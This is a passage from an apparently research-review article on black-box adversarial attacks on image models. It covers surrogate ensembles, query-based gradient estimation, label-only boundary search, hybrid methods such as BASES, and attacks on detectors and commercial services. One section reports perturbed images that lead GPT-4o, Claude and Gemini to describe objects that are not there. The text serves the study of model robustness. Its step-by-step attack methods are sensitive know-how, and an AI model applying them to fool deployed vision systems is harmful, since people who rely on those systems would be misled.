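The same 64 surrogates, all trained without defences, also worked against six defended targets. Two had been adversarially trained, and the other four cleaned each picture before classifying it. Larger ensembles raised the success rate by more than 20% on the adversarially trained models, more than 30% on DiffPure (which uses an image generator to remove perturbations), and more than 70% on a system with a learned denoiser. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding surrogates can break state-of-the-art defences.

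Altered pictures made using ordinary classifiers worked less well on multimodal language models, which accept pictures and reply in text. For these targets, Liu and colleagues switched to 12 surrogates based on CLIP, a method that trains a model to match pictures with captions. A CLIP model's image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. The attack brings the altered picture's embedding close to that of, say, a cat picture, instead of raising the score of a class. The researchers then asked each target to describe the altered picture, and GPT-4 judged whether the description mentioned the cat.

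| Object to be mentioned | GPT-4o, ε = 8/255 | GPT-4o, ε = 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ε = 16/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 42% | 50% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 79% | 82% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 74% | 82% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 80% | 83% |

The headline claim of more than 90% success on GPT-4o holds for three of the five objects, and only at the larger budget, ε = 16/255. The average over all five is 86% at that budget and 47% at 8/255. Both averages use the same 12 encoders, so the difference comes from the budget, not the number of surrogates.

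The measure is also generous, because it counts a description as a success if it mentions the object at all, even alongside noise or distortion. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which rejects any picture whose description mentions such flaws, and report success rates above 30% for most objects at 8/255. They also observe that perturbations made with larger ensembles look more like the intended object. At the extreme budget of 64/255, people can see fur, tyres and antlers in the pictures. A model that reports a cat in such a picture is not entirely wrong, and some of the successes at 16/255 may also occur because the perturbation resembles the object. The three commercial models in the table date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones.

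### Using many surrogates cheaply

Each surrogate requires its own gradient calculation at every step, so an attack with 20 surrogates takes about five times as much computation as one with four. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this extra computation by drawing a new random selection of surrogates at each step. An attack that picks four out of 20 in each of ten steps uses about 18 different models on average, but computes only four gradients per step.

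The experiments used untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of ε = 16 on a 0–255 scale and eight target models, four of them defended. With the momentum attack, using the same four surrogates at every step gave an average success rate of 72.6%. Using a changing selection of four raised the rate to 88.4% for the same amount of computation, and using all 20 at every step raised it to 93.2%. The gains were smaller for attacks that were already strong. For one that also alters the picture's frequency content, the three rates were 92.6%, 95.9% and 97.7%.

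A smaller experiment varied the number of surrogates used at each step separately from the number used over the whole attack. Against four defended targets, attacks with three fixed surrogates succeeded 30.8% of the time. Choosing three from a pool of four at each step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Adding the fourth surrogate to the pool therefore gave nearly all the benefit, even though the attack didn't use it at every step.

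Gradient conflict also seems to have done little harm in these experiments. With four fixed surrogates, the Common Weakness attack reached 73.2%, barely more than the 72.6% of plain momentum, and plain momentum also did very well with 20 surrogates despite the conflict. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with twice the budget Liu and colleagues used, so even a poor direction was often good enough. The choice of method probably matters more for targeted attacks with a small budget, which have less room for error.

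### Number or diversity?

Yang and colleagues also enlarged the pool from four to 40 surrogates while still using four at each step. Success rose noticeably up to a pool of 20 and more slowly after that. One explanation is that the later surrogates resemble those already in the pool. To test the effect of resemblance, they compared ensembles of four models from a single family with an ensemble of one model from each of four families. The single-family ensembles had average success rates between 65.6% and 76.5%, while the mixed one reached 78.5%. Three models from the mixed ensemble reached 73.2%, about the same as four from the ResNet family (73.3%).

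The choice of a single additional surrogate can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Yang and colleagues started with three convolutional networks, whose adversarial images fooled a transformer called DeiT-B 58.8% of the time. They then added a fourth surrogate and let the attack vary which surrogates it used. The success rate on DeiT-B rose to 63.7% or 66.9% when the fourth surrogate was another convolutional network, depending on the network, and to 84.4% or 93.8% when it was a transformer. Adding a transformer helped little against convolutional targets, which were easy to fool in every case. The gain came from having a surrogate similar to the target rather than from diversity itself. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture needs a diverse ensemble to make such a match likely.

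*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, reports that ensemble attacks consistently work well against convolutional networks but give mixed results against transformers. Ensembles made by randomly disabling parts of a single surrogate tend to do worse than ensembles of separate models, because their members are too alike. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) attributes poor transfer between the two architectures to large differences in their gradient directions. Its attack combines gradients from the parts of an image that each kind of model relies on with gradients from the parts it makes little use of. The paper reports average gains of 15.0% and 9.6% over two earlier ensemble attacks.

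An attacker can also use diversity to choose surrogates before the attack begins. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which concerns object detectors, starts with the two candidates whose gradients have the lowest average cosine similarity and adds further dissimilar models until the ensemble reaches the planned size. This is compatible with the Common Weakness attack, which looks for pictures on which the surrogates' gradients agree, because dissimilarity guides the choice of models and agreement guides the later search for pictures. A weakness shared by very different models is more likely to exist in an unknown target than one shared by near copies. Low similarity alone is not enough, because a useless classifier would also have unusual gradients.

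## What can an attacker learn from the target's answers alone?

An attacker without a surrogate can still estimate the target's gradient by sending slightly altered pictures and comparing the answers. This is simplest with a score oracle.

### Measuring a gradient from scores

Let L(x) be the target's loss on picture x, which the attacker can calculate from the scores. Let eᵢ be a change of one unit in pixel value i and none elsewhere. For a small step h, Taylor's theorem gives

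L(x + h eᵢ) ≈ L(x) + h ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½h² ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

L(x − h eᵢ) ≈ L(x) − h ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½h² ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both L(x) and the curvature term, which leaves the two-sided finite-difference estimate:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ) ] / 2h

The remaining error is proportional to h², so smaller steps are more accurate, until the difference between the two answers gets lost in rounding.

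A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a two-sided estimate of the full gradient takes two queries for each, or 301,056 in total. A one-sided estimate, which compares every altered picture with the original, takes 150,529 but is less accurate. Projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step, so ten steps with the two-sided method would take about three million queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, a single two-sided gradient estimate would have cost about $720.

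A rough estimate of the target's gradient is often good enough for an attack, as it is when the estimate comes from a surrogate. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested a one-step attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05. They used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. The classifier still misclassified more than 60% of the photographs.

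### Random directions

The attacker can also change all the pixels at once. Let u be a random direction whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two queries then give the slope of the loss along u:

[ L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ] / 2σ ≈ u · ∇L(x)

Multiplying this number by u produces a vector that equals the gradient on average, because the random contributions from different pixels cancel out. With n directions, the estimate is

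ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

This is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), an optimisation method that Ilyas and colleagues adapted for adversarial attacks. It can start with any number of directions, whereas with the pixel-by-pixel method the attacker learns nothing about a pixel until they test it.

Fewer directions make the estimate noisier. If n is much smaller than the number of pixel values d, the estimate typically has a cosine of about √(n/d) with the true gradient. For a 224 by 224 picture, 25 directions (50 queries) give a cosine of only 0.013. The earlier sign classifier example required a cosine of 0.25, which would take about 9,400 directions (18,800 queries). That is a sixteenth of the queries needed for the full gradient, but still a lot for one step.

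In practice, attackers take many noisy steps instead. The errors of different steps are independent and mostly cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up, as long as the gradient changes little along the way. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples for each estimate. When the number of queries is fixed, more accurate estimates leave fewer steps, and nobody has a formula for the best balance between the two on a real network.

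### What the attacker knows about the gradient in advance

Every finite difference gives one linear equation for the unknown gradient. When there are fewer equations than pixel values, infinitely many gradients fit the answers, and the method of least squares picks the shortest one. This method has the lowest variance of any estimator that fits all the answers. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that NES does nearly as well as least squares when queries are scarce, and they describe NES as optimal in this sense.

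This result assumes that the gradient could be any vector. It is also about estimating a single gradient, so it doesn't rule out a better attack. *Prior Convictions* improves on NES by using two priors, which are things an attacker knows about gradients before sending any queries.

The time prior is that gradients change slowly during an attack. Gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess at the next gradient. The other prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can divide the picture into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour. Tiles of 4 by 4 pixels reduce the 150,528 unknowns to 9,408. By the square-root rule, the same number of queries then gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is up to four times as large, though the gain is smaller when the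 tiles blur detail.

The resulting attack carries an estimate v of the gradient from one step to the next. At each step, it uses two queries to compare v + δu with v − δu, where u is a random direction, and shifts v towards whichever raises the loss more. It then moves the image along v. The researchers compared this attack with NES in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

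| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries when successful | Average queries on photographs that NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| With the time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| With both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

With the time prior, the attack also succeeded on harder photographs, which took more queries. The average in the middle column counts only successful attacks, so it is slightly higher with the prior. The gradient of a surrogate can serve as a further prior.

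An attacker who sees scores can also attack without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (2019) uses random search, which tries a random change and keeps it if the loss moves in the right direction. In Mahmood and Rathbun's description, the ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, then recolours squares at random positions, always changing values by the maximum the budget allows. On three ImageNet classifiers, it failed less often than the attack with both priors and used fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper about defences, still describes it as highly successful with a few dozen queries. Random search uses a score only to decide whether the last change helped, which is one bit of information.

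### Following the boundary with labels

A label oracle is informative only near the decision boundary, so a typical attack has to find the boundary first:

1. Find a picture that the target already misclassifies. This can be a very noisy copy of the original or, in a targeted attack, a photograph of the desired class.
2. Query the picture halfway between this one and the original. Depending on its label, it replaces one of the two endpoints. Ten such bisections narrow the position of the boundary to 1/1,024 of the starting distance.
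3. At the boundary, add small random changes u₁, …, uₙ and record sᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region.
4. Step in that direction, then bisect towards the original again. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original than the last one.

The attacker repeats the last two steps until the picture is within the budget. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) also uses this bisection on tabular data. The Boundary Attack of 2018, an early example, moved along the boundary at random. HopSkipJump later added a direction estimate, according to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025).

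Ray search approaches the same problem by starting from the original picture and looking for the direction θ with the smallest distance f(θ) to the boundary. Measuring f(θ) takes a whole bisection, but checking whether a slightly different direction is better takes only one query, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. The attacker moves the current distance f(θ) from the original picture in the new direction and queries the label there. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction.

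### How much less a label reveals

Xu and colleagues also calculate how well one-bit answers recover a gradient. With q random directions at right angles to each other, the estimate built from signs alone has an expected squared cosine of

(1/d) [ (2/π)(q − 1) + 1 ]

with the true gradient. If the attacker knew the exact slope in every direction, the figure would be q/d. For large q, the signs therefore preserve 2/π, or about 64%, of the squared cosine. An attacker with one-bit answers needs about 57% more directions to get an equally good estimate, which is a surprisingly small penalty.

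An attacker who sees only labels is at a disadvantage mainly because they have to start far from the original picture and use extra queries to return to the decision boundary after each step. Scores are useful at any picture, so an attacker who sees them can start from the original and stop as soon as the label changes. In a targeted attack, scores also show progress towards the chosen class long before it becomes the top prediction.

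### Three restricted settings in 2018

Ilyas and colleagues measured how much these restrictions hindered attacks at the time. They attacked an Inception v3 classifier, with a random target class for each photograph and ε = 0.05. The attacker saw either all the scores, only the top label and its score, or only the top label.

| Answers available | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
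| Top label with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returns a score only for its top class, the original photograph gives no information about the target class. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class. It moves the picture as close to the original as it can without losing the target label, uses NES to raise that label's score again, and repeats these two steps.

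With labels only, Ilyas and colleagues had to construct a substitute score. They added small random noise to the picture 50 times and counted how often the target label remained. Each score took 50 queries, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold increase between the last two rows. The increase therefore reflects this particular method and is little evidence of how much information labels contain. The label-only test also used 100 photographs, compared with 1,000 for the others. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all the scores and $6,500 with labels alone. The label-only attack would also be hard to hide because it sends millions of nearly identical queries.

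Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service, was a harder target. It returned a varying number of labels, its confidence scores were not probabilities, and Google didn't publish the full set of labels. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and altered it until it looked like a group of skiers. With ε = 0.1, the service still gave "dog" the highest score, 91%, and gave "snow" 84%. This was the first targeted attack on the service, but they demonstrated it with only one picture and reported no success rate.

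In the ensemble attack of 2016, only 18% of the targeted pictures transferred to a commercial classifier. By contrast, an attacker who queries the target finds out when a picture has failed and can keep improving it.

### Query counts today

Later attacks that use only labels need far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with 200 ImageNet photographs, again with ε = 0.05 but without a target class. They fooled it on every photograph within a limit of 3,000 queries each. The average was 180 queries and the median was 39, so a few difficult photographs account for much of the total.

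Their method moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so it only has to find a good pattern of signs. It derives the first pattern from the frequency content of the photograph, without any queries. On average, this pattern crossed the boundary at a change of 0.078 per pixel value, compared with between 0.31 and 0.37 for random noise. The attack then flips the signs of whole blocks and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. When the allowed change is 0.05 per pixel value, the first pattern often needs little improvement.

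On Google Cloud Vision, the same attack succeeded on every test image with an average of 19 queries. This result is much less impressive than a comparison with the skiers example suggests, because the attack was untargeted and the service has thousands of overlapping labels.

Targeted attacks still take thousands of queries. Xu and colleagues count an attack on a 299 by 299 picture as a success if the ℓ2 distance from the original is below about 16.4, which corresponds to a typical change in each colour value of about 3% of its range. Against Inception v4, the best untargeted attack without a surrogate brought the average distance below this threshold within 2,000 queries, while the best targeted one needed between 8,000 and 10,000. That targeted attack, developed by Xu and colleagues, draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions, which exploits the similarity of neighbouring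 pixels much as tiling does. Without this restriction, its average distance after 10,000 queries was 24.02 instead of 15.37. Ilyas and colleagues used a different norm, but the fall from millions of queries to about ten thousand is too large for that to explain.

Smaller differences in query counts between papers are less meaningful because test setups vary. *ADBA* (2024), which introduced an earlier label-only attack, reports average query counts of up to almost 800 across six models, while Liu and colleagues measured an average of 249 for the same attack on their ResNet-50. To allow fairer comparisons, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) built *BlackboxBench*, which runs 29 query attacks in one framework on the same datasets.

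*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls score-based attacks generally stronger than label-only ones, and *Random Logit Scaling* says they need dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands. The second claim is out of date for untargeted attacks on undefended classifiers, where label-only attacks now also need only dozens. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, however, the best version of the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded only 50.5% of the time within 1,000 queries.

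### Is there a minimum number of queries?

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, whatever its method. Experiments can only show that some number is enough. In the paper, the attacker sends q yes-or-no queries to a two-class classifier, then commits to a rule that changes any input by at most ε. The rule must cause at least half as many errors as the best possible attack. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds on at least 99% of training sets. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct answers and the training algorithm, but not the training set.

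The main argument is short. The answers to q yes-or-no queries can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce. Then 2^q rules can't cover more than 2^q · s of them, and the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s)

If s is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. A learner is harder to attack if its decision boundary varies more between training sets, a property Głuch and Urbanke describe as high entropy.

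They apply this to two simple learners. The first is a nearest-neighbour classifier that separates two parallel line segments in a plane. An attacker who wants to cause nearly the maximum number of errors needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training points, because the boundary in each place depends only on nearby points, so finding it in one place doesn't help locate the rest. A straight-line classifier for the same task should be far easier to attack, because two bisections locate two points on the line, which determine all of it.

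The other learner is a small network that squares its inputs and has to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid that takes about d² numbers to describe completely, so Głuch and Urbanke expect about d² queries to be enough. They prove that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d, but only for a simplified model in which the classifier's errors form a single cap in a random position. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

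Neither result covers a deep network trained on photographs. A more general theorem gives a guarantee that grows with accuracy, but very slowly, and only if the errors are not concentrated on particular inputs. In the most favourable case, a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time and that an all-knowing attacker could always fool is guaranteed to be safe against only about five queries. Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any classifier. Its guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 picture, ignoring constants, the guarantee is meaningful only for perturbations smaller than about 1/388 of the distance between the classes.

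The theory doesn't conflict with a median of 39 queries either. That figure is for fooling a classifier on one picture, while the theory's attacker needs a rule for the whole data distribution. This attacker can also train any number of surrogates without querying the target. If, for nearly every training set, adversarial examples made on these surrogates cause half as many errors on the target as the best possible attack, the query complexity is zero. The high untargeted transfer rates between similar classifiers suggest that some real networks may come close to this.

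## How are surrogate models and queries to the target combined?

A transfer attack can't repair an image that fails, and a query attack starts with no information about the target. Hybrid attacks combine the two and make up for both weaknesses. They differ mainly in what the surrogate supplies: a starting image, directions to test, a smaller space to search, or a model that the attacker retrains as the target answers queries. Most of these attacks assume a score oracle.

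### A starting point

Hybrid Batch Attacks, an early method, combines the two in the simplest way. The attacker makes an adversarial image on the surrogates and sends it to the target. If the image doesn't fool the target, the attacker starts an ordinary query attack from it instead of from the original image.

Cai, Song and colleagues tested this idea in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), using 20 surrogates and Square Attack for the second stage. They ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 16 on a 0–255 scale. The first query succeeded for 75.5% of the pictures. Square Attack then had up to 500 queries for each remaining picture and succeeded on 33.9% of them, after an average of 238 queries. Overall, 83.8% of the attacks succeeded, with an average of 24.5 queries per success. This average is not typical of individual pictures, because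 about nine in ten successes took a single query and most of the others took far more than 24.5. The surrogates are not used after the first query, so the second stage is as slow as any other search over the pixels.

### Directions worth testing

The attacker can also consult the surrogate at every step of the search. Let p be the direction of the surrogate's gradient, and let α be its cosine with the target's true gradient. The attacker measures how fast the target's loss changes along p, and does the same for q − 1 random directions at right angles to p and to each other. Multiplying each direction by its measured slope and adding the results gives an estimate of the gradient. As *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* explains, no other combination of these q directions is closer to the true gradient. The expected squared cosine between the estimate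 and the true gradient is

α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(d − 1)

where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, 50 random directions alone give a cosine of about 0.018. If one of the 50 is a surrogate's gradient with α = 0.25, the cosine rises to 0.25, nearly all of it due to the surrogate. If the surrogate is useless, the measured slope along p is close to zero, so p gets almost no weight and the attacker has wasted only one direction. Checking the surrogate against the target is therefore cheap insurance against a bad one.

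Three published attacks use surrogate directions in different ways. P-RGF uses the surrogate's gradient as a prior and draws its random directions from a 7,500-dimensional subspace. ODS gives random weights to the surrogate's 1,000 class scores and computes the change to the image that would raise the weighted sum fastest. This change affects the surrogate's output much more than a random change to the pixels, which usually has little effect on any class. GFCS tries its surrogates' gradients first and switches to ODS directions when those gradients fail.

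### A smaller space to search

TREMBA uses surrogates to train a generator, a network that turns a code of 1,568 numbers into a perturbation. The attacker then uses queries to adjust the code instead of the 150,528 pixel values. By the square-root rule for random directions, a gradient estimate from 25 directions has a cosine of about 0.13 with the true gradient in the space of codes, compared with 0.013 in the space of pixels. The attacker must train a separate generator in advance for each target class, and the search is limited to perturbations that the generator can produce.

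*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two related methods. CGAttack learns a probability distribution over adversarial perturbations from surrogates, then keeps some of its parameters fixed and adjusts the rest using the target's outputs. AdvFlow adjusts a pre-trained image generator with NES queries. The paper criticizes many of these methods for depending on transfer from a surrogate or on additional training.

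### BASES: searching over the weights of an ensemble

The attack that Cai and colleagues propose, called BASES, has the smallest search space of all. It starts from the ensemble attack with averaged losses but gives each surrogate its own weight. For surrogates f₁, …, f_N and target class t, the weights w₁, …, w_N are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner attack looks for the perturbation that minimises

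Σᵢ wᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

It uses projected gradient descent on the surrogates and sends no queries. Different weights lead to different pictures, so the attacker can search over N weights instead of all the pixels. The outer search works as follows:

1. Give every surrogate the weight 1/N, run the inner attack and send the resulting picture to the target. Stop if it succeeds.
2. Choose one surrogate. Make two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by a step η and one with it lowered by η, and rescale each set so that it adds up to 1.
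3. Run the inner attack for each set and send both pictures to the target.
4. Keep the set whose picture gives the lower target loss, then go back to step 2 with another surrogate. Stop as soon as any picture succeeds.

Each update takes two queries, however many surrogates there are. Suppose the attacker has three surrogates and uses a step of 0.1. The weights start at (0.333, 0.333, 0.333). Raising the first weight gives (0.433, 0.333, 0.333), which becomes (0.394, 0.303, 0.303) after division by its sum, 1.1. Lowering it gives (0.233, 0.333, 0.333), which becomes (0.259, 0.370, 0.370) after division by 0.9. The attacker sends the target one picture made with each set of weights and keeps the set whose picture gives the lower loss.

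Suppose the three surrogates' gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The target's gradient is closest to the first surrogate's, with a cosine of 0.6, compared with 0.1 for each of the others. A single ℓ2 step along the weighted sum of the surrogates' gradients then has a cosine with the target's gradient of 0.46 with equal weights, 0.51 with the first candidate weights and 0.39 with the second. With the margin of 1 and target gradient norm of 4 from the earlier example, the first-order account gives required budgets of 0.54, 0.49 and 0.64. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 therefore fails with equal weights but succeeds after one update to the first candidate weights.

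Cai and colleagues found that adjusting one weight at a time had a similar success rate to using the exact gradient of the target's loss, which a black-box attacker can't compute. They also found that weighting the losses worked as well as weighting the logits or better, contrary to the earlier finding of Dong and colleagues.

The weights can't explain all of the improvement, though. The experiments used 20 surrogates, each with an initial weight of 0.05, and set η to 0.005. A limit of 50 queries allows 24 updates, so most of the weights change only once, by about 10%. Yet on VGG-19, an older convolutional classifier, the success rate rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50. According to the published pseudocode, the attack also keeps the perturbation for the selected weights, so the next inner attack appears to continue from it. Some of the gain may come from this longer optimisation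 and from having two new images to choose from at each update. A test with fixed equal weights and the same number of inner steps would separate these effects.

### How much BASES saves

The main comparison used 1,000 photographs, each with an assigned target class, and ε = 16. BASES could make up to 50 queries per photograph, and the other attacks up to 500. The results for VGG-19 were as follows.

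| Attack | What the surrogates supply | Numbers to search over | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, then Square Attack | Starting point | All pixel values | 64.7% | 34.1 |
| P-RGF | Gradient direction | 7,500 | Almost 0% | – |
| ODS | Directions that change class scores | 1,000 | 49.0% | 261 |
| GFCS | Gradients, then ODS directions | 1,000 | 89.1% | 101 |
| TREMBA | Generator | 1,568 | 89.2% | 92 |
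| BASES | Pictures from a weighted ensemble | 20 | 95.9% | 3.0 |

The comparison with TREMBA is somewhat unfair because TREMBA's generators came from four surrogates, while BASES used 20. Cai and colleagues say that with four surrogates BASES still does better when queries are few, but that TREMBA can overtake it with more queries. The comparison with GFCS is better evidence for the method itself, because GFCS had the same 20 surrogates as BASES. GFCS uses one surrogate per query, whereas BASES uses all 20 to make each image.

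BASES's advantage over TREMBA nearly disappears on untargeted attacks. Against VGG-19, BASES needed 1.2 queries on average and TREMBA needed 2.4, and both succeeded more than 99% of the time. The ensemble's first image already fooled the target in over 94% of cases, so further searching could improve little.

Cai and colleagues also tried untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 photographs and ε = 12. They changed the service's top label 91% of the time with an average of 2.9 queries, compared with the 8 that TREMBA's developers had reported for a similar test. They did this without knowing the service's model or its full list of labels, although changing the top label to any other is an easy goal.

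The attacker sends fewer queries but does far more computing. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, preparing one query took about 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 seconds with ten and 18 seconds with 20. With 20 surrogates, an average attack on VGG-19 thus takes just under a minute, and one that uses all 50 queries takes 15 minutes. This trade-off is good for an attacker who has to pay for queries or wants to avoid attention, but poor if the target answers thousands of queries a minute for free.

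### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each box. Different detectors use different loss functions, so one detector can dominate a weighted ensemble. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, combined Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 and found that the loss of YOLOv3 was nearly 60 times as large. With equal weights, the inner attack therefore mostly ignores Faster R-CNN. Before searching over the weights, they set each one to the average loss over the surrogates divided by that surrogate's own loss, so that all the weighted losses start out equal.

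The goal was to make each target detector report a chosen object in place of a real one, with ε = 10 on a 0–255 scale and at most five queries. Against RetinaNet, a detector built from convolutional layers, the attack succeeded 11.6% of the time without the search or balancing, 24.3% with the search alone, 30.9% with balancing alone and 53.2% with both. Balancing helped more than the search on this target, even though it needs no queries. On DETR, which uses a transformer, the rates in the same order were 5.6%, 15.4%, 12.2% and 29.0%. Neither surrogate was a transformer, and with both techniques the attack succeeded less often on DETR than on any of the other four targets.

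### Why low query counts depend on similar surrogates

BASES can only send pictures that some set of weights produces. If none of these pictures fools the target, further queries can't help. In the example with three surrogates, suppose the target's gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with each surrogate's gradient. Equal weights would then be best, but the combined gradient would have a cosine of only 0.17 with the target's, and the attacker would need a budget of 1.44. A pixel-by-pixel search doesn't have this limit, but it may take hundreds of thousands of queries.

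The ensemble contained close relatives of all three main targets: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. All of these models, like the targets, were trained on ImageNet. More than half of the images fooled VGG-19 on the first query, before the target had given any feedback, so ordinary transfer explains much of the low average of 3.0 queries.

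Similarity between the surrogates and the target also complicates the results on ensemble size. With four surrogates, all three targets were difficult to fool. With ten, BASES fooled DenseNet-121 98% of the time, and with 20 it reached 100% on both DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. Cai and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger and more diverse ensemble. But the first four surrogates included no DenseNet or ResNeXt model, and the next six included one of each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more surrogates from the effect of having one from the target's family.

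The attackers ran BASES on VGG-19, saved the sequence of perturbations it produced, and tried them in order on six other classifiers that returned only labels. Five of the six misclassified nearly every picture as intended. On the sixth, a large vision transformer called ViT-L-16, success rose from 18% on the first attempt to 63% by the end of the sequence. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer. The attack also didn't use the target's answers to choose the next picture, so a search that could use the target's scores might have done better.

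Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that many transfer attacks rely on knowing the target's training data and number of classes, and that this knowledge inflates the reported success rates. This objection also applies to the ImageNet tests of BASES, though less to its test on Google Cloud Vision.

### Surrogate priors for label-only targets

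With a label oracle, the attacker can't directly measure the slope of the target's loss along a surrogate's gradient. *Boosting Ray Search* (2025) solves this for ray search, which looks for the direction with the nearest boundary. The attacker first follows the current direction to the surrogate's boundary and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, and computing it takes no queries to the target.

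It is hard to decide how much weight to give a surrogate's gradient, because a single query shows only whether a small turn in some direction helps, not how much. The paper's first method, Prior-Sign-OPT, uses one query per direction and so gives the surrogate's gradient the same weight as each random direction, which wastes a good surrogate. With 200 directions on a 32 by 32 colour picture, even a perfect surrogate would produce an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only 0.07, compared with 0.20 for random directions alone.

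The second method, Prior-OPT, combines the random directions into one using single queries. It then uses bisection to measure the slope along that combined direction and along each surrogate's gradient. With one surrogate, the expected squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²)[ (2/π)(q − 2) + 1 ]/(d − 1)

For a 224 by 224 image, a surrogate with α = 0.1 is about as useful as 2,400 random directions and requires one bisection.

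In practice, the benefit depends on the choice of surrogate. The researchers ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on a vision transformer, ViT, and recorded the average distance from the original after 10,000 queries. The distance was 4.57 without a surrogate and worsened to 5.20 with a convolutional surrogate, ResNet-50. Adding ConViT, which combines features of both architectures, reduced it to 3.61. The pattern was similar for attacks on Swin Transformer, where the distance was 9.90 without a surrogate, 9.63 with ResNet-50 alone, 4.90 after adding ConViT and 2.58 with five surrogates. But ResNet-50 alone was enough against the larger ResNet-101, cutting the distance from 4.75 to 2.16. In theory a bad surrogate should do almost no harm, but the bisections still use up queries and the measured slopes are only approximate. In their 2026 work on label-only attacks, Liu and colleagues also remark that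 surrogate-assisted attacks get much worse when the architectures differ, and that using an ensemble reduces the problem.

Prior-OPT isn't the best choice for every query budget, despite the paper's claim that it significantly surpasses all other methods in untargeted attacks. After 1,000 queries on ViT, its average distance was 26.5 with both surrogates, while SQBA, an earlier hybrid, reached 12.9 with ConViT as its only surrogate. Prior-OPT was ahead after 5,000 queries.

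Targeted attacks gain less from surrogates. After 20,000 queries on ViT, the average distance was 8.27 without a surrogate, 12.65 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates and 7.54 for Prior-Sign-OPT with the same two. One likely reason is that a direction leading to the chosen class on the target may lead to a different class on the surrogate. The attacker then has to choose another class for the surrogate, which makes the surrogate's gradient less reliable.

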